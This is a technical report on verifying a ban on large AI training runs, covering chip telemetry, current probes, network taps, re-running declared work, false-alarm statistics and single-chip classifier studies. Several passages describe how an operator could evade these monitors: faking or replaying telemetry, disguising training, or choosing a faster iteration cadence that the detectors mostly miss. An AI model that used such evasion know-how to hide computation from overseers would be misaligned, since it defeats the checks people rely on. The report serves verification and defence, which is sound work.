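# Validating tools that detect AI training while large training runs are banned

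## What a training halt must check, and why the checking tools are hard to test

A training halt is an international agreement that bans AI training runs above a set size. An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, billions of them in a current language model. Training produces or changes a model by adjusting these weights until the model does its task well. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, and it leaves the weights unchanged. People who propose a halt mostly want to stop large-scale training and allow inference. But both run on the same chips in the same data centers, so an operator (the company or state that runs the chips) could promise to do only inference and train in secret.

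A halt therefore needs a verifier, a party that checks compliance without relying on the operator's word. The verifier needs tools that can tell training from inference, and good reason to trust their results. The obvious way to test such a tool is to try it on many large training runs, which a halt bans. No halt is in force as of December 2026, so anyone with enough chips can still make such runs and record them.

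### What a chip does in training and in inference

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training step begins with a batch of text. In the forward pass, the chip pushes the tokens through the model's layers, gets a prediction for each next token and measures how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and computes the gradient: for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimizer update then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In its plainest form the rule is

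new weight = old weight − step size × gradient.

Most optimizers used in practice also keep running averages of past gradients, so a chip's memory holds more than the weights during training. A large run repeats the training step thousands or millions of times.

The usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as many as running the model over it once. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat this as a physical limit on cheating, because an operator can spread the extra energy use over time but cannot avoid it and still change the weights. The limit holds per token, however, so a verifier who does not know how many tokens the chips processed cannot infer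 much from their electricity use.

A large run spreads each batch over thousands of chips, and each chip computes gradients for its own share of the text. Before the weights can change, the chips must exchange and combine these gradients, which sends a burst of data through the network. Their power draw drops while they wait for the exchange to finish. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the drop at about 80% within milliseconds for an NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-center chip, and estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. The high-power phase typically takes up 55 to 80% of each cycle, according to profiling studies used in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025).

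The power draw of a large training run rises and falls in a regular rhythm, called its iteration cadence, because each step resembles the one before. This rhythm can be strong enough to show on the public grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that a year of grid measurements by Dominion, an electric utility in Virginia, contained a rhythm of about 0.40 hertz, or one cycle every two and a half seconds, which engineers at first took for a stability problem.

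The optimizer update leaves a smaller mark, but a sensor on a single chip can detect it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200. The update consists largely of moving numbers in and out of memory, which leaves the chip's arithmetic units with little to do, so the current dips briefly but deeply. Inference has neither a backward pass nor an optimizer update.

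An inference request has two phases. During prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, loading the weights and the cache from memory for each token. *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy and draws high power for a short time, while decode spends most of its time waiting for memory and draws less power for longer. In a case study in *AIMeter* (2025), which ran a model with 7 billion weights on one NVIDIA A800, prefill power peaked nearly 90 watts above decode. Inference may also involve fewer servers working in step, so the load of the whole building fluctuates less than in training, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*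 (2026).

None of these differences reliably separates training from inference on its own. Prefill is a forward pass, so a chip that processes long documents all day works much as it would in the first part of a training step. A training job on one chip doesn't exchange gradients with other chips. In reinforcement learning, where a model generates many answers and then learns from their scores, much of the computation is inference, with occasional weight updates.

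### One halt, written out

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted a halt article by article. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization that expects powerful AI built under current conditions to kill everyone. In their draft the United States and China lead a coalition of states, and a technical body runs the checks. The rules depend on the size of the run:

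| Computation in the run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval by US and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would have covered models near the state of the art in 2025. The drafters set the threshold low because they expect it to become less cautious over time. By the estimate they use, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three every year.

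The draft also requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Each state has 120 days to hand over a register of these clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips and the links between them. The threshold of 16 is based on how fast such a cluster could train a model. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Sixteen of them, at half that rate, do about 1.6 × 10^16, which adds up to 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years. A cluster small enough to stay off the register is therefore too slow to practically break the ban. But a registered data center with 16,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about eighteen hours at the same efficiency.

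Inspectors cannot tell what a registered data center does with its chips by counting them. Scher and colleagues consider preventing large training runs either by making sure that nobody has the hardware or by monitoring how people use it. They choose monitoring because it lets existing AI services continue, but it requires inspectors to tell training from inference. Their proposed article on chip use allows inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chip, and the re-running of work that the operator has declared. If the technical body judges that its methods cannot give sufficient assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and someone must verify that they stay off. Honest operators could therefore have to shut down their chips if the tools are unproven.

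Small runs and approved runs stay legal, so detecting training is not enough to establish a violation. The technical body may also grant exemptions above 10^24 FLOP for activities it considers safe, and a large test run would need one of these exemptions.

### The proposals and their tools

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) offered the first full design for checking training rules through the chips. Firmware on each chip would save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments. The operator would keep a transcript of every run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would draw a random sample of chips and check that each fingerprint belonged to a permitted run. Larger runs use more chips, so inspectors would need to sample fewer chips to catch one. Shavit calculated that, for an owner of 100,000 chips, about 770 samples a year would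 give a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10^25 FLOP within a month.

Shavit pointed out that there was no straightforward way to determine whether a chip was training a neural network or doing an unrelated job such as climate modeling. Until someone found one, the design would have to exempt a fraction of the chips from logging. Two later surveys looked for ways to solve this problem. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought it would be hard to classify a chip's work from signals like power consumption when the opponent is a state, but perhaps feasible if the verifier got temporary access to the operator's code and could collect correctly labeled examples. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described six layers of checking, three that rely on people (whistleblowers, staff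 interviews and national intelligence work) and three that are technical. The technical tools in these proposals, and in the experiments since, fall into four kinds.

Chip telemetry is the set of readings a chip reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari record nine of these readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They feed them to a workload classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to identify what a chip is doing. Telemetry costs almost nothing, works on NVIDIA chips already in data centers and doesn't reveal the weights or the training data. But the operator's own software reads the counters, so an operator could invent the numbers or replay readings from permitted work while running something else. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and say their results depend on hardware that protects and signs the readings.

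An external sensor belongs to the verifier and sits outside the chip. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used measures only current, but it does so about ten million times a second, and the reading doesn't pass through the operator's software. To change the trace, the operator has to change the computation. However, someone has to install the probe on the operator's premises, protect it from tampering and probably keep watching it. A classifier can also work on these traces. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead uses a signature check, which is trained only on the work that the operator has declared and flags whatever departs from it. With coarser sensors, such as power meters on whole racks, a verifier can estimate how much computing took place in total and check whether the declared work accounts for it.

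Network measurements rely on the fact that chips exchange gradients during training. Baker and colleagues describe taps that record a random sample of the data passing between chips, which the verifier compares with the traffic that the declared work should produce. Recording all the data would require redesigning proprietary hardware right next to the chip, and the verifier can't use encrypted traffic without the key. Scher and Thiergart favor the blunter measure of limiting the links between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal connections while its external links carry enough data for tokens but too little for gradients. This limit hinders large training runs instead of detecting them, so it depends less on the ability to interpret recorded traffic. However, each group could still train on its own.

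A verifier can directly test an operator's account of what its chips did by re-running some of the declared work. The operator keeps records of the work, and the verifier picks random pieces, runs them again on hardware that both sides trust, and checks that the results approximately match. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the operator commits to the evidence before learning which parts the verifier will challenge, so it cannot change the records later. A successful re-run shows that a declared job was real, but the chips may also have run undeclared work. To rule that out, the verifier still needs a sensor or a tap that accounts for the remaining time and power.

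### Size, honesty and time

The published tests of these tools differ from the job that a halt would give them in three respects.

The first is size. Kimpson tested on one chip with a model of 168 million weights, and Gargiulo and Kulp on one chip with models of up to 21 billion. Rahman and Tajdari went up to servers with eight chips. Frontier training uses thousands. A single chip never pauses to exchange gradients with others, so a test on one chip lacks the large power swings that are the most conspicuous sign of a large run. A tool that works without this sign should do better with it, and Rahman and Tajdari did find training on several chips harder to hide than training on one. But a large run also divides the work in ways that a small one does not, so each chip may show a part of a training step that the tool was never tested on. And a verifier who cannot afford a sensor for every chip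 will have to measure whole racks, where the signals from many chips add together. Engineers would normally settle these questions with a full-scale trial.

Testing the tools against a dishonest operator is harder. In these tests the researchers, or colleagues working with them, played the cheating operator. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training and say that these do not amount to a comprehensive evaluation. Kimpson tried five but did not test an operator who tunes the disguise against the detector. Rahman and Tajdari went furthest, with five rounds of attack and defense, and in the last round the attacker could study the classifier's internals. A state could use far more people and money, practice in private for months, and try only when it expected to succeed. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent of that kind throughout, and MIRI's *Summary* of their report concedes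 that indirect methods are difficult to make robust against cheating. The MIRI draft would complicate testing further because it restricts research that could endanger the verification methods. That seems to include inventing ways to fool a monitor, so a test program would presumably need permission for its own attackers.

Even an honest, full-size test would cover only the chips and training methods of that year, and the trace can change later without anyone trying to cheat. For example, Jensen and colleagues built a system that uses filters and batteries at the rack to protect the grid from sudden power swings. It turns an abrupt 80% drop into a gradual slope over tens of seconds, so a verifier who measures power upstream of such equipment would lose much of the iteration cadence. Training methods change too, and Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, which would let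 many smaller data centers act as one.

A halt would slow some of this, because the MIRI draft restricts research on training methods. But the draft lets chip production continue under monitoring, and the halt could last for decades. After some years, the data centers would be full of chips on which nobody had done a large training run. Recordings from before the halt would come from older hardware, and the verifier could get new recordings only through an exemption.

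### How ready the tools were in late 2026

In a 2024 survey, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of verification approaches needed years of research before anyone could use them. Baker and colleagues wrote in a 2025 survey that the technical layers would "likely be circumventable" until there was substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a survey from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues rated rules on data-center computation as unverifiable then, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

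The experiments on hidden training came after these judgments and give reason to revise part of them. Rahman and Tajdari distinguished training from other work with 98% accuracy across nine chip models, Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% with the current probe, and in November 2026 Kimpson flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded stretches of training. These results are enough to conclude that the signals can be used to identify training, at least on single chips and small servers. It is still unknown whether a tool would keep working on a large cluster with a hostile owner.

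Much of the supporting hardware is also not ready. Telemetry needs chips that can protect their own readings, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms in 2025 and expected them to need two to five more years of development. External sensing at the finest grain would take about one device per chip, which Baker and colleagues estimate would mean making and installing millions of devices. Few people work on these problems, though the number is growing. According to nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, about 40 people attended one treaty-verification workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May, which covered trustworthy evidence about AI systems more generally.

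A halt that began under these conditions would have to rely on human inspectors. Scher and colleagues plan for this by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first and keeping chips off if nobody can verify their use.

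## Deciding what the tool must detect and how often it may err

A tool with 98% accuracy could be excellent or useless. The figure depends on what the testers counted as training, how many chips took part and how much of the test material was training. Before anyone tests a tool for use under a halt, the verifier should write down a claim that a test could refute. For example:

> When 4,096 or more chips at one registered site train a model together, the tool raises an alarm before the run reaches 10^23 FLOP, in at least 95% of runs. When a cluster does only permitted work, the tool raises at most one alarm in 7,000 days.

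Every figure in this example is a choice, and some of the choices are much harder to test than others.

### What counts as training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's weights, whether by gradients or by another search or learning method. This includes pretraining, which creates a new model from a large body of data, and fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further. Fine-tuning matters more than its size suggests because between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many will be public. A halt cannot recall these models, so the draft limits further training on them to 10^23 FLOP.

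Reinforcement learning is the difficult case, because the weights change only after the model has generated many answers, called rollouts, and a program or another model has scored them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) estimates that, for a model with N weights, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it about 6N. Generation therefore accounts for about a quarter of the computation, but it takes a much larger share of the time, because a chip that generates one token after another mostly waits for data from memory. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in each training step. In its own test, with shorter answers, the share was 49 to 58%. Rollouts also run on the same software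 that companies use to serve models to customers.

A sensor may therefore record long stretches that look like inference, with short updates in between. Monitoring tools usually judge a recording in short pieces called windows, which can easily fall between two updates. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a training step of about 413 seconds in which the weight update took about 10 seconds. If such steps follow one another without a pause, about a quarter of all five-minute windows contain no part of an update. For five-second windows, the share is about 96%. Kimpson counts a window as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer update. That was reasonable for the short training steps in his experiment, but a tool could score perfectly by this definition and still fail to detect training during most of a reinforcement learning run. The claim about what the tool detects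 should therefore be about whole runs rather than single windows.

The MIRI draft also leaves open whether rollouts count toward the limit, although it includes reinforcement learning. *Planner-R1* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with smaller language models, counted only the weight updates, although it put the rollouts' computation at typically the same order of magnitude. The European Union's guidelines seem to favor counting rollouts, since developers must include the generation of synthetic data in their totals, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Without a settled rule, two honest operators could report quite different totals for the same run. Counting the rollouts seems safer, because otherwise an operator could report most of the chip time as ordinary inference. A tool could look for at least one physical difference between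 the two. Chips that generate rollouts need the new weights after each update, while chips that serve a finished model keep the old ones.

Negotiators may also disagree about whether thresholds should cover only pretraining or also later training and even inference, a dispute that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes. The case for including inference is that it can substitute for training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer or tries many times. Even a perfect training detector would not catch this substitution, and none of the existing threshold rules that the paper reviews attaches a duty to inference.

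An operator could also spread a run over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a secret network of small groups of chips, each below the size that requires registration, which compute gradients on different data and combine them over the internet. The paper proposes also requiring registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In its simulations, this forces an evader to use five times as many sites and nearly doubles the cost. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI expects whistleblowers, chip tracking and inspections to expose it. A monitor inside a registered data center cannot help detect such a network, so the example claim covers only registered sites.

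Splitting a run over several registered sites is a different problem, because a monitor at each site can record part of it. Ten sites that each devote 1,000 H100s to the run would together reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, though each would contribute only 10^23. Either the tool must detect training on as few as 1,000 chips, or the verifier must limit the links between sites, as Scher and Thiergart propose for groups of chips.

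### Total computation and chips working in step

The ban is on total FLOP. A sensor responds to something else, namely how many chips are working in step at that moment. The two are related by

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilization,

where utilization is the fraction of the peak speed that the run achieves. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization it does about 4 × 10^14, which gives the following times:

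| H100s in the run | FLOP in five minutes | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 4,096 | 4.9 × 10^20 | 1.7 hours | 17 hours | 7 days |
| 100,000 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

These times could easily be wrong by a factor of two. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a pair of language models, estimates the larger model's training computation from measured utilization, which reached 85% in one stage. The total was 2.2 times what a flat 30% utilization would give. The MIRI draft assumes lower-precision arithmetic at half the peak speed, which makes every run in the table two and a half times faster.

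Within a single five-minute window, a run on 100,000 chips passes 10^22 FLOP, the point above which the MIRI draft requires approval. By then it has used only about 1% of the banned amount, which makes short runs on many chips attractive as tests.

The opposite case, a small run that lasts a long time, is more worrying. In a data center with 100,000 chips, a hidden run on 1,000 of them is 1% of the load and reaches 10^24 FLOP in a month. Baker and colleagues warn that a small fraction of all AI computation could fall within the margin of error of analog sensors. The example claim starts at 4,096 chips, so the verifier would need another claim for smaller groups, with a longer deadline. The extra time helps because a month contains more than 8,000 five-minute windows in which to find evidence.

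The deadline for detecting a run should be set in FLOP rather than hours, because a run on more chips performs more FLOP per hour. An alarm after 12 hours would be early enough for a run on 4,096 chips, but on 100,000 chips it would come five hours after the run had broken the ban.

Sensors are better suited to checking a cap on processing speed than a limit on total FLOP, because a verifier could check a speed cap from a short recording, without knowing when the run began. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. Their bans start between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and two of them also cap processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second. At the rate used in the table, 25,000 H100s would reach the lower cap.

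Under a limit on total FLOP, a tool may correctly detect training that is legal. The MIRI draft, for example, lets 4,096 H100s train for 1.7 hours without approval. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that their power monitor would also detect permitted fine-tuning, and that energy use gives only a loose bound on the size of a run. The simplest solution is probably to require operators to declare all training on more than a certain number of chips, however short, so that the tool only has to detect undeclared training. This rule would be stricter than the MIRI draft.

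### One violator among a thousand clusters

Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 clusters, and one of them is training in secret. Over some period the tool has a 99% chance of flagging the violator and a 1% chance of flagging each innocent cluster. The verifier should then expect about one correct alarm and ten false ones, so any particular alarm has only a 9% chance of being correct. The result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate:

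| False-alarm rate per innocent cluster | Expected false alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 91% |

When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if a tool's error rates are low. This is easy to overlook in published results because test collections contain so much training. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier detected 98.9% of training with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, and that 97% of its alarms were correct. About 62% of the runs in their collection were training. With the same error rates and one violator among 1,000 clusters, only 3% of the alarms would be correct.

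Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator would prefer a sensitive setting and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would prefer the opposite. A sensitive setting is sensible if alarms are easy to check, but a bad choice if every alarm causes an international incident or forces a data center to shut down.

An alarm can be treated like an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, a comparison Kimpson makes, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. Suppose inspectors respond to each alarm by re-running some of the operator's declared work, and that this second check exposes 99% of violators and wrongly implicates 1% of innocent operators. Of the ten false alarms, an average of 0.1 would remain after the second check, and a cluster that failed both checks would have about a 91% chance of belonging to a violator. This calculation assumes that the two checks err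 independently, but an unusual legal job might cause both to err.

The number of alarms that inspectors can investigate thus determines the acceptable false-alarm rate. If they can handle one false alarm a week across 1,000 clusters, each cluster may cause one every 7,000 days, which is the figure used in the example claim. The verifier should choose this figure first, set the tool's threshold to meet it, and measure detection only at that threshold. Otherwise the test would overstate how sensitive the tool will be when inspectors use it.

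### What a test can show about each kind of error

Inference of any size stays legal during a halt, so a verifier can run the tool on full data centers for months and count the false alarms. The verifier cannot measure how often the tool misses large training runs in the same way, because each trial would need such a run, which the halt bans, and an operator who hides one will not report that the tool missed it.

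To measure the false-alarm rate, the verifier needs clusters where its own staff choose the work or watch it closely, because an operator whose site triggers an alarm may actually be training. The work also has to resemble what data centers normally do. Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many simultaneous users among the gaps in their data, and under a halt this would be the normal work of most large AI data centers. Their false-alarm rate of 3.06% could be higher or lower there.

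Suppose the tool stays silent for T hours of permitted work. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rT). This chance drops to 5% when rT is about 3, so a silent test shows with 95% confidence that

r < 3/T.

The confidence level means that a tool with a false-alarm rate above the upper bound would have less than one chance in twenty of raising no alarms during the test. In Kimpson's experiment, the signature check raised no alarms while the chip was generating answers for declared inference, but the recording lasted only 0.475 hours. The upper bound is therefore 6.3 false alarms an hour, or about 150 a day. Kimpson gives this bound himself and calls it loose.

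To support the figure of one false alarm in 7,000 days, a verifier would need 21,000 days of monitoring without a false alarm. This is feasible, since monitoring 1,000 clusters at once would take three weeks. If the tool raises one false alarm during the test, the requirement rises to about 33,000 days.

For detection, each trial is a whole training run. A tool that detects a run with probability p will detect n independent runs in a row with probability p^n. The lowest detection rate that a perfect score can support is the p for which p^n equals 5%:

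| Independent runs, all detected | Detection rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

One miss raises the number of runs needed for 95% from 59 to 93.

Ten successes in ten trials may look convincing, but a tool that misses a quarter of all runs could get the same result by chance. Nobody is likely to permit 299 full-size runs during a halt. Even at five minutes each, on 100,000 chips, they would use 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the MIRI draft's threshold for banning a single run. Fifty-nine such runs would use 7 × 10^23. A 95% detection rate is therefore about the most that a test program could hope to show directly at full size. Showing a higher rate would require smaller runs and an argument that their results carry over to large ones.

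These numbers also apply only to the kinds of run that the testers sampled. Suppose a tool always detects nineteen disguises and never detects a twentieth. Its detection rate on an even mix is 95%, but a hostile operator who knows which one it misses will use that one. To support a claim about hidden training, the verifier needs 59 successes for each disguise it considers realistic. However many trials it runs, the results won't cover disguises that nobody thought of.

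### From windows to a decision about a run

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, each meter would produce about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 such windows. A thousand meters would produce almost 3,000. Rahman and Tajdari used half-minute windows, so the rate they found would produce even more false alarms, about 88 a day on every chip that did only permitted work.

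The tool therefore has to combine many windows before it raises an alarm. One way is to wait for several flagged windows close together. Kimpson's monitor starts an alarm when it has flagged three of the last five windows. This method is simple and seems to work, but its false-alarm rate is hard to calculate in advance.

An anytime-valid test comes with a calculated limit. It keeps a running total of the evidence, and the verifier can look at the total after every window and stop whenever it likes without raising the false-alarm rate above the limit. Kimpson and colleagues used one in their simulations of facility power. It works as follows:

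1. The tool gives each window a score, with higher scores for windows that look more like training. It compares this score with the scores of 5,000 windows that contain no training, and computes p = (1 + number of training-free windows that score at least as high) / 5,001.
2. It converts p into a factor, e = 1 / (2√p). An average-looking window with p = 0.5 has a factor of 0.71. A window with p = 0.01 has a factor of 5. If a window scores higher than all 5,000, the factor is about 35.
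3. It multiplies the factors of all windows so far and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm over the entire period of observation.

With α = 0.001, the product must exceed 1,000. Two windows with the highest possible factor, 35.4, give a product of about 1,250, so the alarm comes after ten minutes.

The limit on false alarms follows from a result called Ville's inequality. While nobody is training, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the factor averages 1. The product then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes all of it on a fair bet in every round. However long he plays, his chance of ever reaching 1,000 dollars is at most one in a thousand. In 2,000 simulated days without training, the test of Kimpson and colleagues raised three false alarms, which is consistent with the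 limit.

The simulated runs began when observation began. A verifier who watches a cluster for years has an additional problem, because the product shrinks while no training takes place. A typical window without training reduces it by almost a fifth, so after one day without training it is around 10^−24. A run that started then would need about 18 windows with the highest factor, or an hour and a half, to trigger an alarm. By then, 100,000 chips would have done 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the deadline in the example claim.

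The remedy is to restart the test often and require more evidence each time. With hourly restarts, one false alarm in 7,000 days means one in 168,000 tests, so the product of the windows' factors must exceed 168,000. Four windows with the highest factor are enough. If a restart falls at a bad moment, the alarm could take up to 40 minutes, just within the 42 minutes that 100,000 chips need to reach 10^23 FLOP. So a very low false-alarm rate adds little delay when each window gives clear evidence.

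Monitoring for longer doesn't help when the windows give no evidence. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 runs with the most effective disguise they found, and for 25 of them the product did not grow on average, so the test would not catch those runs however long the monitoring lasted.

### Why windows and meters are not independent

All of these calculations assume independent trials, and the anytime-valid test's guarantee assumes independent training-free windows. This is rarely true in a real data center, where a cluster may serve the same model with the same settings for weeks. If that job resembles training at noon, it will still resemble training five minutes later, and the test will keep multiplying the evidence from each window as if it were independent until it raises a false alarm.

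Kimpson's recordings contain a small example of clustered errors. He made five recordings of the same kind of permitted work, on four different days, and divided them into 850 windows. The signature check flagged five windows, each the first of its recording, so something about the start of a job evidently looked unusual. A verifier who treated these errors as random would expect false alarms at any time of day, but they would come whenever an operator started a job.

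Missed detections also cluster in certain kinds of training run. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, how well one disguise worked depended on the run's iteration cadence. The tool detected almost every window when the cadence was below about 0.8 cycles a second, but only 8 to 20% of windows when it was above about 1.1. The average detection rate over all windows is too low for the slower runs and too high for the faster ones, and an operator could choose the faster cadence.

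A rough formula shows how much information correlation can destroy. If every pair of windows has the correlation c, then n windows are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 288 windows of a day are worth about ten.

Meters at one site have the same problem, because they share a power supply, a cooling system and often an operator who updates all the software on the same night. One update could set off every meter in the building. Three weeks without an alarm from 1,000 meters in one data center is therefore much weaker evidence than three weeks without one from 1,000 clusters in different places, although both total 21,000 days. A verifier should spread the test over many sites, operators and seasons, and count simultaneous alarms at one site as a single event.

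Each run counts as one detection trial. Fifty-nine five-minute windows from one five-hour run are therefore one trial, and repeating a run 59 times with the same settings shows little about any other run. The 59 runs should differ in the model, the site, the day and the way the operator divides the work among the chips. Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier with 26,496 windows from 1,396 runs. They kept all windows from a run together, so they never tested the classifier on a window from a run it had learned from.

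## Testing on single chips and servers

The cheapest way to test a monitoring tool is to use one chip, one sensor and programs whose purpose the tester knows. Such tests would stay legal during a halt. Rahman and Tajdari used about 117 chip-hours for all their recordings. Even if all those hours had been spent on training on an H100 at 40% utilization, the total would be about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 2% of the threshold at which the MIRI draft requires approval.

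A test of a workload classifier has four steps:

1. The tester writes scripts for training, for inference and for unrelated work such as physics simulations, and starts each one several times from scratch while the sensor records.
2. A program cuts the recordings into windows and reduces each window to a list of numbers, called features. They describe, for example, the average power, how much it varies and whether the variation repeats at a regular interval.
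3. The tester sets some recordings aside and fits the classifier to the rest, which means adjusting it until its labels match the known ones.
4. The tester fixes the alarm threshold, runs the classifier on the recordings set aside and counts the errors.

Both main studies of hidden training used a random forest, which combines several hundred decision trees. Each tree labels a window using a series of yes-or-no tests on its features, and the forest outputs the most common label.

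### Nine counters, read once a second

In a study published in June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters that NVIDIA chips have had since the Pascal generation of 2016. The counters show how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the host computer. The study covers 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card with 6 gigabytes of memory to the B200, a data-center chip with 192 gigabytes. The largest servers had eight chips.

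Of these runs, 867 were training, ranging from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights spread over several chips. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were something else, such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering or idling. The random forest labeled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. It was almost as accurate on five-second windows.

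Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves from memory, is not enough to identify training. Training has a typical range, but 101 of the 286 non-training setups that Rahman and Tajdari tried on an H100 also fell within it, including many that processed prompts. The classifier therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time. It also needs to combine them in complicated ways, since logistic regression, which weights each feature and adds up the results, reached only 89.8% on the same data.

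The 98.2% figure mixes easy and hard cases. Almost half of the training runs were disguised, and other runs with the same disguises were in the fitting data. The classifier made no errors on new runs of familiar, undisguised work. When Rahman and Tajdari left every run of one ordinary workload out of the fitting data and tested on that workload, accuracy averaged 97.6%. For an honest operator, then, errors come mainly from unfamiliar jobs. The 97.6% average could reflect a few errors on each of the roughly 90 ordinary workloads, or two workloads that the classifier gets wrong every time. The second case would be much worse for a data center that runs one of those two workloads all day.

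Rahman and Tajdari then tested whether the classifier works on chip models it wasn't fitted to. They fitted it to eight models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each of the nine. It scored 100% on eight of them and at least 99.4% on the B200. Fitting it to a single model worked less well. When fitted to one data-center chip and tested on another, it stayed above 90% accuracy, but when fitted to a consumer card, it often scored below 50% on data-center chips, which is worse than chance. A verifier should therefore collect recordings from many kinds of data-center hardware and not use consumer cards to save money.

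The near-perfect scores are somewhat less impressive than they look. When the H200 was left out, the fitting data still contained two versions of the H100, a chip of the same generation. The two versions of the A100 were likewise closely related. The B200, the only data-center chip of its generation in the collection, was also the only chip on which the classifier made errors. Many scripts ran on several chips, so the classifier was tested on new hardware but mostly on familiar programs.

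### Ten million readings a second from one cable

In a September 2026 study, Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a power cable and responds to changes in the current's magnetic field. The coil cannot measure a steady current, so it cannot measure total energy use, but it does record rapid changes. Gargiulo and Kulp stored ten million readings a second.

Researchers recorded 17 language models on one H200 GPU, each doing inference and three kinds of training. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several small batches before updating any weights. The researchers also recorded 25 programs unrelated to AI. They recorded everything ten times, for a total of 930 five-second recordings.

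The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy when tested on models that were absent from its fitting data. Labelling every recording "training" would have been 54.8% accurate, because 510 of the 930 were training.

The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training, because the current dips and its frequencies shift during the update. The phases of a training step differ most below 200 hertz, which suggests that the method needs fewer than ten million readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp confirmed this by thinning out the data. Accuracy was still 94.6% at about 38,000 readings a second.

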